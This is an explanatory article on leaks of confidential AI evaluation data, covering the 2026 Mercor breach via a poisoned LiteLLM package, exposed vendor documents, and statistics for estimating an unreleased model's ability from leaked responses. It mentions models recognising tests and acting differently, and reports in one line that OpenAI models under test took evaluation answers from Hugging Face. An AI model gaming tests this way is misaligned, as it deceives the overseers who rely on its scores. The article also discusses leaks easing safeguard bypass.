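# Leaks of Confidential AI Evaluation Data: Scoring Rubrics, Test Items and the Outputs of Unreleased Models

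## What model evaluation data is and who holds it

AI developers, the companies that train large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, test their models during training, before release and afterwards. Evaluation data is everything these tests use or produce: the questions, reference answers, scoring rules, model outputs, scores and run settings. Some of it is public, but developers and the firms they work with keep much more of it private, and private material sometimes leaks. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor, a company that sells training and test data to developers, lost Meta as a client because of a breach.

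A test's content is distinct from its design. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues count as content the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching an answer to the key, and the method for combining individual scores into a total. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. An organisation can publish the design without revealing any questions, so a leak, in the sense used here, is nearly always a leak of content or results.

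### One question, from prompt to stored record

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how its next model handles medical questions from the public, and a contract physician writes this question: "My father is 71 and takes warfarin. On Thursday he started an antibiotic for a urinary infection. His nose has been bleeding for twenty minutes. Can it wait until Monday?" The question is the prompt, the input the model receives.

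It matters which version of a model is tested, because a developer has many at any time. A pre-release model is one that the public cannot use yet, sometimes a version from the middle of training. A pre-mitigation model is a version without its safety training or filters. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that testers ask for these "helpful-only" versions because a model that refuses dangerous requests gives a poor idea of what it could do if it complied, and because running the same test with and without safeguards directly measures the safeguards. Developers have good reason to limit who can use a version that refuses nothing. The two labels are independent, since a pre-release model may already have all its safeguards and a developer can keep a pre-mitigation version of a model released months ago.

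Scores also depend on the settings used to run the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common format for test results, lists temperature, the number of samples and the stopping rule among the settings that can change a score substantially and that public leaderboards often leave out. The software that runs the test can matter just as much. The paper cites one model, LLaMA 65B, with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because the testing software was different.

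Suppose the response tells the user to take his father to urgent care today, explains that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect, and describes how to pinch the nose. It also suggests skipping tonight's warfarin. If the model reasoned in writing before it answered, that reasoning may go into the record too.

A program can't check an answer like this the way it can check a sum, so the physician has also written a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached: ten for urging care today, six for the drug interaction, four for mentioning a clotting test, two for first aid, and minus eight for telling the father to stop or skip his warfarin without medical advice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls yes-or-no criteria like these "atomic"; looser rubrics grade a whole dimension, such as clarity,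 on a scale. Criteria also come from different sources. Some restate the task, some apply professional standards, and some are drawn from a model's earlier mistakes, which makes the rubric partly a record of what the model used to get wrong.

The grader who applies the rubric may be a person, but is often another model. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors grading financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. In the test protocol of *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training, a grader model judges every criterion three times, and the score is the weighted sum of the averaged verdicts divided by the total of the positive points. The invented response would earn 18 of 22 points before penalties. If the grader penalizes the remark about tonight's dose in two of its three passes, the response loses two thirds of the eight penalty points and scores about 58%. A grader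 that penalized the remark every time would give 45%, and one that never did would give 82%, so a careful record includes the grader's identity.

Testing software records all this in a file. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, writes a log for every run. According to the software's documentation, *Log Files*, a log holds the task, the model, the generation settings, the token counts and the overall results, and then the input, output, target answer and score for each sample. If a member of staff later corrects a score, the log keeps the old value along with the author of the change and the reason for it. For agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, the format of Batzner and colleagues can also record every tool call. Such files can run to several gigabytes, so Inspect lets a user open only the header. Somebody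 who obtains just the header sees the settings and overall results, while somebody who obtains the whole log also sees the test items, the target answers, and the model's outputs and scores on each item.

### Why test material is often training material

A language model first learns by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. The next stage, post-training, includes showing the model good answers to imitate. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a prompt many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A computer can score answers in mathematics and programming, but the warfarin question needs another method, such as a grader using a rubric.

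A test therefore needs a prompt and a way of scoring the response, and so does this kind of training. Training uses the resulting score to change the model, rather than just recording it. *RAR^2* uses the same formula for a prompt's test score and the training reward, apart from extras for length and format. The prompts and rubrics can also come from the same dataset. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. For one set of experiments, the researchers held back 1,000 prompts as the test and drew 3,500 from the rest for training. *Autorubric* (2026) similarly split 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, 80/20 between training and validation.

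Those research papers use published data, whereas the evidence on commercial practice is mostly testimony. In an interview, Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, distinguished material that a model reads from material that measures success, such as a question with a rubric. He called the second kind the most valuable, because models can attempt the problem "many, many times" and learn from the scores (Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*). Foody sells such material, so he has an interest in promoting it. But Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) also describes contractors writing scoring guides used both to teach and to evaluate models.

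A leak of evaluation data is often also a leak of training data, but not always. A developer that wants an accurate score has to keep some questions out of training, and outside evaluators try to keep theirs from the developer entirely. The format of a leaked file doesn't show whether its contents were also used for training. Developers have commercial reasons to hide their training methods, so outsiders can mostly only guess how much evaluation and training data overlap at any one company.

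### Who holds copies

Several people have already handled the warfarin question, and the physician has a draft. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on this kind of work, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with Mercor. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria, which other workers then reviewed. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training. Contractors in her position hold parts of the data without being told whose it is, though one who sees enough of it may guess the client. Non-disclosure agreements cover the work.

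The vendor that hires the contractors has the fragments in one place, with the client's name attached. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their number at 30,000. Its clients have often included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Advisor Perspectives, and it now plans an office in Asia to win more customers there, including Chinese developers (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). One vendor can thus hold material that competing companies would never show each other.

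The developer has the fullest set, since it alone has the model and can add responses and scores from every version.

Outside evaluators, whether private or governmental, bring their own tests and take away results. Some private evaluators work for several developers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one testing firm that reportedly served all three companies. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where the evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer would rather not share, while the developer may want to see test questions that the evaluator has to keep secret.

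Government institutes also hold evaluation data, some of which is sensitive for reasons unrelated to any company's interests. For example, a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may contain harmful information in its questions and answers. Some government bodies have long kept their tests secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face-recognition software, often keeps its test images secret even after an evaluation ends, as Truong and colleagues describe.

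Hosting platforms are the easiest holders of evaluation data to forget. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, keeps hidden test sets for its final rankings. Inspect can write its logs to storage at Amazon, Microsoft or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The provider of a commercial model also receives test prompts when the model is tested through its API, the interface through which other programs use it. Each call has to include the whole prompt, and the provider may log it. Bucknall and colleagues write that this is partly why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI puzzle test and not on the fully held-out part.

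When the grader is a hosted model, its host also receives the prompt, the response and the rubric together. *Autorubric* scored responses with a Google model, and Gunjal and colleagues used an OpenAI one. The grader in *RAR^2* was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anybody can download, so an evaluator could run it without sending anything to a third company.

### What each record could give away

The value of a leaked file depends on who reads it. A rival developer might use leaked responses for distillation, which means training one model on the responses of another. An attacker looks for a way to jailbreak a model, that is, to get around its safeguards. A future model has no purpose in the matter at all, but it may absorb a leaked file if the file ends up in its training data. These are the possibilities, before any evidence on how often they come true:

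| Record | What a rival could learn | What an attacker could learn | What a future model could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and reference answers | Which skills and markets the developer is working on; questions ready for use in training | Which dangerous topics the developer tests and which it seems to skip; sometimes hazardous facts | The answers, so that its score overstates its ability |
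| Rubrics | The developer's idea of a good answer, with weights, in a form that can serve as a training reward | Where the line between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer runs | How to meet the listed criteria without the wider skill |
| Responses | What a pre-release model can do; text for distillation | Requests that got past the safeguards; harmful content from a pre-mitigation model | The tested model's style and reasoning; what a test looks like |
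| Scores | Strong and weak subjects, and progress between versions | The categories in which safeguards fail most | Little alone; next to responses, which answers to prefer |
| Settings and names | Code names, stage of development, sampling methods, suppliers | People and firms to target; which safeguards were on | Cues that a conversation is a test |

The entries cover three harms. One is the loss of commercial secrets, which hurts the developer or the data vendor. Human-made data is expensive to assemble, and a leak lets others get it without paying the vendor. A developer's training and sampling methods may also give it an advantage that lasts only until competitors learn them.

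A leak can also help people attack the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that leaked details of a model's guardrails could make them easier to bypass. They add that good safeguards are worth copying, so the same document can be both a commercial secret and useful to attackers. The people at risk include anyone the attacker goes on to harm.

The last is the loss of a valid test. When questions or answers enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. A leaked rubric can do damage even if no questions leak, because a developer can train a model to meet the criteria. Leaked transcripts might also increase evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

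A leak can cause one of these harms without causing the others. If the warfarin question were posted on a public website, it would be spoiled as a test item but of little use to an attacker. A pre-mitigation model's working answer to a request for malicious code might contain nothing that a rival developer wants. A rival that secretly buys a set of rubrics and never publishes them may gain commercially without making other companies' scores on that test less meaningful. Its own score would become less meaningful, and customers comparing its model with another company's would have no way of knowing.

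## How evaluation data has leaked

In March 2026 intruders stole data from Mercor, a vendor whose contractors write and grade test questions for several competing developers. The theft is the best-documented leak of this kind, but most public claims about the stolen data come from the thieves or from people who read the small samples the thieves posted. Other evaluation data leaked without a break-in, because a vendor let anyone with a link open its documents.

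### How the intruders reached Mercor

The intruders came in through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same format. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

A hacking group called TeamPCP slipped malicious code into Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check each new version of their software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe what went wrong in *Security Townhall Updates*. The release process fetched Trivy without specifying a version and ran every step in one shared environment, so the scanner had access to the credentials for publishing new versions. The tampered scanner read those credentials, and the attackers used them to publish two LiteLLM versions of their own. They did not change the project's main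 source code, so a programmer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware collected credentials and files from each machine that installed it and sent them to a remote server. Companies that had already pinned LiteLLM to a specific version didn't receive the malicious versions, but Mercor did. An intruder can keep using stolen credentials after the malware is gone, until someone revokes them.

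The malicious LiteLLM upload happened on 24 March, at 10:39 UTC according to Dholakia and Jaff. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates it to 27 March, and reports that an early lawsuit does the same. The later date probably comes from confusion with the same campaign's attack on a second Python package, Telnyx, which Datadog Security Labs, a security research group, dates to 27 March. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, gives 24 to 30 March as the period when the intruder had access to the company's systems.

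The accounts also differ on how long the bad versions of LiteLLM were available. Most reports repeat LiteLLM's estimate of about 40 minutes. According to PyPI, 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and the versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI puts the first user report at 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload. The download count fits PyPI's figure better, because LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every user fetched the newest version.

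The 40-minute window only limits when Mercor could have installed the bad package. By Mercor's account, the intruders then had about six days. Copying the 4 terabytes that the thieves claimed would take roughly 62 megabits a second over that time, which many home internet connections can manage. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis of samples that the thieves released, argues that 40 minutes was too short for such a large theft and that the intruders may have had another way in. That remains possible, but the size of the theft is not evidence for it.

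The campaign may also have reached holders of evaluation data other than Mercor. LiteLLM is a natural choice for running the same test on several companies' models. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, lists Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim, a week after the upload. Any other victims may have had less reason to come forward.

### What the thieves claimed to have

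On 30 March Lapsus$, an older extortion group, announced that it had Mercor's data. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got it. Researchers at the security firm Wiz thought that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

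Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. A million rubrics of 3 kilobytes each would fill only 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the total. The claimed size therefore doesn't show how many of the rubrics Mercor's contractors wrote were included, if any.

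The figure of about 4 terabytes comes from the thieves, although The Next Web reports it as Mercor's own finding. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the claim, and the findings that Mercor published in June give no total. Mercor's letter to contractors does confirm that the intruder downloaded data.

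The first samples gave little evidence that evaluation data had been taken. Nolan, citing the news site TechCrunch, says they included what appeared to be Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors.

Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, gives the alleged asking price as $1 million for non-exclusive use, so the group could sell the same files repeatedly. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Kannegieter reasons that if the files cover a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the labour in them cost many times the asking price. That is a fair estimate of the cost of commissioning the work again, but a poor guide to what anybody would pay, because a buyer can't check the whole set beforehand and knows that competitors can buy it too. None of these accounts names a buyer. *Anatomy of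 Mercor's Data Breach* adds Lapsus$'s claim that Mercor paid a ransom and that the group went on selling anyway.

### What Mercor and its clients said

Meta reacted most strongly, pausing its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, according to a WIRED report relayed by TechRepublic. Meta made no public comment. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and a spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's user data, according to Benzinga. The Next Web reported on 4 April that Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure. The publication also said it understood that Google was assessing the damage.

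Meta's pause is not good evidence that something valuable had leaked. Meta stopped before anyone outside had established what the thieves held, and a cautious client might do the same without knowing what was taken. OpenAI's decision to carry on is no better evidence that nothing valuable had leaked, because OpenAI was also still investigating.

Commentators also disagreed about how much had leaked. Kannegieter, writing soon after the theft, thought it unclear how much annotated data or how many process secrets had leaked, as opposed to information about the contractors. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* quotes Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, as writing that an "incredible amount" of advanced training data was "now just available to China". Lapsus$ was offering the files for sale, so a Chinese company could in principle have bought them, but Tan's remark includes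 no evidence that one did.

Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with outside specialists, including Google's security firm Mandiant. It said the breach affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million "experts", and no employee data. Mercor also called the impact on customer information "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It added that all frontier labs had increased their work with the company over the previous few months.

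The early lawsuit that The Next Web describes gives a figure of more than 40,000 people. Since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million, the theft could match that figure and still be "very limited". There is no comparable figure, even a disputed one, for customer data. One developer's rubrics might be a tiny part of what Mercor holds and still be everything that developer wanted to keep secret. Mercor says it gave each customer the findings specific to that customer, so the developers probably know more than the public does.

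The claim about the frontier labs is hard to reconcile with later reporting. 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, wrote on 22 July that Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor, and Dina had treated Meta as a lost client two weeks earlier. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Mercor's overall sales still grew, whatever the other developers found in their own inquiries. The Chinese report, which draws on a financial document obtained by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, with about 91% of it from companies that build AI models.

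Contractors sued within days, and HR Dive counted at least four of their class actions in a federal court in Northern California in April. The law firm Hausfeld gives a filing date of 21 April for its own case on its page *Mercor Data Breach*, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suits two days later. The complaints concern personal data such as Social Security numbers, recorded interviews and facial biometrics. The suits may eventually reveal more about how the breach happened, but the plaintiffs have little reason to ask what happened to a client's rubrics, though a developer suing over trade secrets might.

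### What the samples contain

*Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* is the only public first-hand account of the stolen files. It is based on two small sample files that Lapsus$ released. They show the structure of Mercor's main database, with one or two example rows per table. They also show parts of the workspaces where Mercor managed its annotation projects on Airtable, an online service that combines a spreadsheet with a database.

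According to the analysis, the files contain prompts, rubrics, graded responses and settings for automatic graders. They also contain pairs of responses with a judgment of which was better, in some cases with the models' written reasoning. Outputs of unreleased Apple models are stored with the temperature and other sampling settings. One set of rubrics exists in more than a dozen copies dated from August 2025 to January 2026, so a reader with the full files could see how the criteria changed. The analysis also lists tasks and criteria for Mercor's own series of benchmarks, which covers fields such as law and medicine.

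Some of these claims are better supported than others. The writer saw actual rows from certain tables, including an Apple model's response to a prompt. For many others, the writer had only the names of files and tables, in a directory of 84 workspaces and 1,055 files. For most of the 4 terabytes, the writer had only the thieves' description. The analysis often doesn't distinguish between these kinds of evidence, and calls the Airtable export "a complete AI training data theft". The directory suggests that the export was broad, but it doesn't show how many records each file holds. A table named for rubrics might contain ten thousand of them or three trial entries.

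The analysis is also more convincing about some companies than others. The Apple outputs are in a workspace with Apple's name and have version labels for Apple's models. That is decent evidence of where they came from, though a version label alone can't show whether Apple later released the same version.

The evidence about Anthropic is much weaker. The analysis attributes a project comparing Claude with GPT-4 to Anthropic, but any company choosing between the two models might run such a comparison. Elsewhere, the analysis places the same project in a workspace whose name marks it as a demonstration. It also treats records of coding agents that ran on Claude as evidence, but these could just mean that Mercor uses Claude.

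Screenshots of contractors' work may have exposed client material, despite Mercor's assurance that its customers' own platforms limited the damage. Mercor had contractors install monitoring software that took a screenshot every few minutes while they were on the clock. The samples include an index entry for one screenshot, with the title of the open window and the address of the web page. The analysis reports that the thieves claim to have the screenshots too. If they do, some may show a client's prompts and rubrics even though Mercor never stored those as files. The analysis describes the index but not the screenshots. The index also has a field for whether a screenshot is blurred, so the software could apparently hide at least some of what was on screen.

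### How leaked tables get misread

Mercor started as a recruiting business, and its database contains many systems for scoring people, including job interview rubrics with points and a pass mark, criteria for ranking applicants, and performance reviews of contractors. Searching it for "rubric" or "evaluation" will turn up many results that have nothing to do with testing models.

A later blog post shows how easily this goes wrong. It presents one of the leaked tables as OpenAI's method for ranking model outputs. The table records comparisons between two items at a time, with a winner, a loser and a written reason. Mercor turns the results into a ranking, which the analysis identifies as a Bradley–Terry model. In such a model every item has a strength, and the chance that item *i* beats item *j* is

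*s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*)

where *s* stands for strength. An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times out of four. Given enough wins and losses, a computer can work backwards to the strengths that best explain them. This produces a full ranking even if no judge ever compared more than two items at once.

A table in the Mercor leak ranks job applicants, and its columns identify the winner and the loser by their résumés. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* describes the table in its chapter on hiring. A blogger who worked from published accounts of the leak missed that context and thought the table ranked language models, perhaps because researchers rank models the same way. A rival that relied on the blog post would be copying a recruitment tool.

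Some of Mercor's task definitions name OpenAI models as automatic graders. The same post makes the less obvious mistake of concluding from this that OpenAI uses each generation of its models to grade the data that trains the next. OpenAI may well do that, but the leaked setting doesn't show it, because anybody with an account can use an OpenAI model as a grader, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their research on rubrics. Readers could infer something about OpenAI from the setting only if they knew that the tasks were for OpenAI and that OpenAI, rather than Mercor, had picked the grader.

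The one hint about the client is that some task instructions forbid contractors to use any language model except ChatGPT. The analysis argues that such a rule only makes sense if the work is meant for a particular vendor's training. That is a reasonable guess for those tasks, but it doesn't show who was behind the other tasks in the same database or who chose the grader.

### Documents that anyone could open

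Scale AI, another large data vendor, exposed its clients' material in 2025 by keeping many of its instructions for contractors in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents. They included manuals that Google had marked confidential, which described faults in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should help fix them. Other documents concerned projects for Meta and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing of documents from the systems it managed.

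The evidence from Scale is much firmer than anything from the Mercor breach. Reporters read whole documents where Scale had put them, while the Mercor analysis rests on a row or two per table, released by people who were trying to sell the rest. Nobody can reconstruct who else read Scale's documents. Anyone with the link could open them without giving a name, so Scale had no reliable way to tell a contractor from a competitor. Contractors sign non-disclosure agreements, but a friend who was forwarded the link would not have signed one.

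A manual that describes a chatbot's faults in plain language, as the Bard manuals did, is easier to use than most leaked evaluation data. Someone who obtains a log of scores has to work out what the scores mean and which settings produced them. But the Bard manuals were old by the time Business Insider described them. Google had renamed Bard to Gemini in early 2024 and had replaced the underlying models more than once, so a rival reading the manuals in 2025 would have learned more about how Google directs its contractors than about any weakness it could still exploit.

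Surge AI, another vendor, similarly left guidelines for its contractors open to the public. They set out what a chatbot should and shouldn't say on sensitive subjects. They resemble a rubric without the points, since a grader could use them to decide whether a response is acceptable. It is less clear whose standards they represent, because a vendor may write guidelines for one client, for several, or to train its own workers, and a developer may change them before they affect a model.

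### When one leak helps with the next

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and, as Kannegieter describes, withheld it from release because of its potential for cyberattacks. People without authorisation used it that month. According to press reports, they combined a contractor's access with naming patterns learned from the Mercor leak.

This is the clearest reported case of anybody using the Mercor data. They used a mundane part of it, the pattern in model names, and needed no rubrics or graded responses. The pattern would have been useless without the contractor's access. Somebody with that access might also have found the name another way, for instance by asking a colleague, so the leak may only have made the intrusion easier. Model names that followed no pattern would have removed that advantage.

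This kind of access is more useful than a file of leaked responses. The file contains answers to questions someone else chose, possibly from an older version of the model, and the reader has to guess the settings. Someone who can use the model can ask it any question, repeat the question, and see how the answer changes.

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test took evaluation answers from Hugging Face.

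### Incidents since August 2026

Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, to a well-known criminal group that stole account information, billing information and access credentials. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they reached those machines through the provider. They got internal data, billing records and "datasets and other AI-related data". Notion, which makes workplace software, announced that the breaches had affected some of its customers.

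Greig doesn't say what the stolen datasets were for. They could be test data, since customers may use the models a company hosts as graders, but they could just as well be data that customers supplied to train their own models. The second breach came through a supplier's supplier, so an evaluator in the same position could lose its test items through a cloud company it had never dealt with.

In September somebody offered what looked like stolen code from Mistral, a French developer. According to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026), the company denied a new breach, and the code closely resembled material leaked in May. Nothing connects that code to evaluation data, but the episode illustrates how a leak could be counted twice, because old files can go back on sale months later and look like a second theft. The Mercor files could resurface in the same way.

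A rival can also get similar material by paying the vendor for it. Куликова's Russian-language report *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* describes how the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that it was helping those customers copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics founded competitors of Mercor, so they have something to gain from the charge. Selling newly commissioned data to another customer is not a leak, though passing on an earlier client's confidential rubrics would be. Some cases fall between these two, and no security team can prevent them. For example, a physician who has spent months learning how one developer wants medical answers graded will bring that knowledge to the next project, whoever the client is.

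## Estimating an unreleased model's ability from leaked responses

A rival that obtains another developer's test prompts and an unreleased model's graded responses can estimate how good that model is before it comes out. The rival gives the same prompts to a model it already knows, either its own or a commercially available one, and compares the two models question by question. If it also has the rubrics, it can grade both sets of responses with the same grader, so that it doesn't mistake lenient grading for greater ability.

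### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose that 400 prompts leak, each with one response marked right or wrong. The unreleased model got 70% right. The rival runs a known model on the same prompts and it gets 62%. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

| | Known model right | Known model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model right | 220 | 60 | 280 |
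| Unreleased model wrong | 28 | 92 | 120 |
| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

The gap is 8 points, and some of it could be luck, because another 400 questions might have suited the known model better. The standard error measures this. It is roughly the amount by which the gap would vary if somebody kept drawing fresh sets of 400 questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives two ways to calculate it. One needs only the overall scores:

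√(0.70 × 0.30 / 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 400) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

This treats the models as if they had sat different exams, so that either could have had the easier one. The other way pairs the answers. The difference between the models is +1 on the 60 questions that only the unreleased model got right, −1 on the 28 that only the known model got right, and 0 on the remaining 312. These differences average 0.08, and their variance is 88/400 − 0.08² = 0.2136, which gives

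√(0.2136 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

With pairing, the 95% range for the true gap runs from about 3.5 to 12.5 points. Without it, the range is 1.5 to 14.5.

The gap depends entirely on the 88 questions where the models disagree. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 28 would happen only about once in a thousand times. To get the same precision from overall scores alone, the rival would need about 830 questions instead of 400. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar advantage across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, where pairing results by question cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. A leaked log with a result for every question is therefore much more useful to a rival than a leaked summary.

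Even so, 400 questions are too few to tell close models apart. Kotawala applies the usual standard, that a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To meet it, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.5 points in this example. Detecting a 2-point gap would take roughly 4,300 questions if the models disagreed as often as they do here. Public leaderboards have the same problem. Kotawala found that 11 of the 40 gaps were too small to detect reliably with the number of questions used, as were 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. A few hundred leaked items might show that a new model is much better, but probably not which of two close competitors is ahead.

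Related questions increase the uncertainty. If one contractor wrote four variations on each of 100 problems, a model that can solve one variation can probably solve the others. In the extreme case, the 400 questions provide only as much information as 100, the standard error doubles to 4.6 points, and the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error on a real reading test.

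Randomness in the models' own answers also adds noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many tests that in paired comparisons this noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest significant gap is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. It falls to between 2 and 4 if each model answers every question many times and the tester averages the results. A rival can do this for its own model, but if the leaked file has only one response per prompt, it can't do the same for the unreleased model, and the noise from that model's answers remains.

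### Why some items tell more than others

A question that every model gets right can't help anyone compare them, and neither can one that every model gets wrong. The makers of exams such as the SAT use item response theory to work out how much each question does tell them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a common version of it to language models, in which the chance of a correct answer is

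P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. If *a* is 2, the chance is 88% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 98% for a model two units above it.

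The amount that one answer tells about *θ* is the item's information:

*a*²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item gives the most information about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. With *a* = 2, the information is 1 for that model, 0.42 for a model one unit more able and 0.07 for a model two units more able. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. Ten items whose difficulty equals the model's ability give a standard error of 0.32, the same as about 140 items that the model gets right 98% of the time. Discrimination also matters, because doubling *a* quadruples the information from an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

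To use the formula, a rival needs *a* and *b* for each leaked item, and it can only get them from the results of other models. Such results already exist for public tests, and Hofmann and colleagues used those of 102 models. For private prompts, the rival would have to run the other models itself. A hundred models and 400 prompts make 40,000 responses, which is a small job for an AI developer. The rival can then find the value of *θ* that best fits the unreleased model's right and wrong answers to the leaked questions, and use it to predict the model's performance on questions that never leaked, provided it knows their difficulty and discrimination. If the estimate were 1.5, for example, the model would have a 12% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty 2.5 and discrimination 2.

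### How few items are enough

Researchers developed these methods to make testing cheaper, and their results indicate how small a useful leak could be. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They took the published results of 395 models, used most of them to choose the questions, and checked the method on the rest. The estimated score was within about 2 percentage points of the true one on average and almost never more than 4 points off.

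Later methods need fewer questions because they choose them during the test. Hofmann and colleagues' procedure updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, then picks the most informative question for that level. On MMLU, this gave more valid and more stable results than random selection, with a fiftieth of the questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten questions chosen this way were enough for several of the benchmarks.

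A rival with only leaked responses can't choose more questions to ask the unreleased model. If those responses are a random handful, the rival should expect a larger error than these papers report. However, a developer has good reason to write private prompts that are difficult but not impossible for its newest model, and such prompts are informative about its ability. A leaked private set could therefore reveal more per question than an old public benchmark does, though nobody has published a test of this on leaked data.

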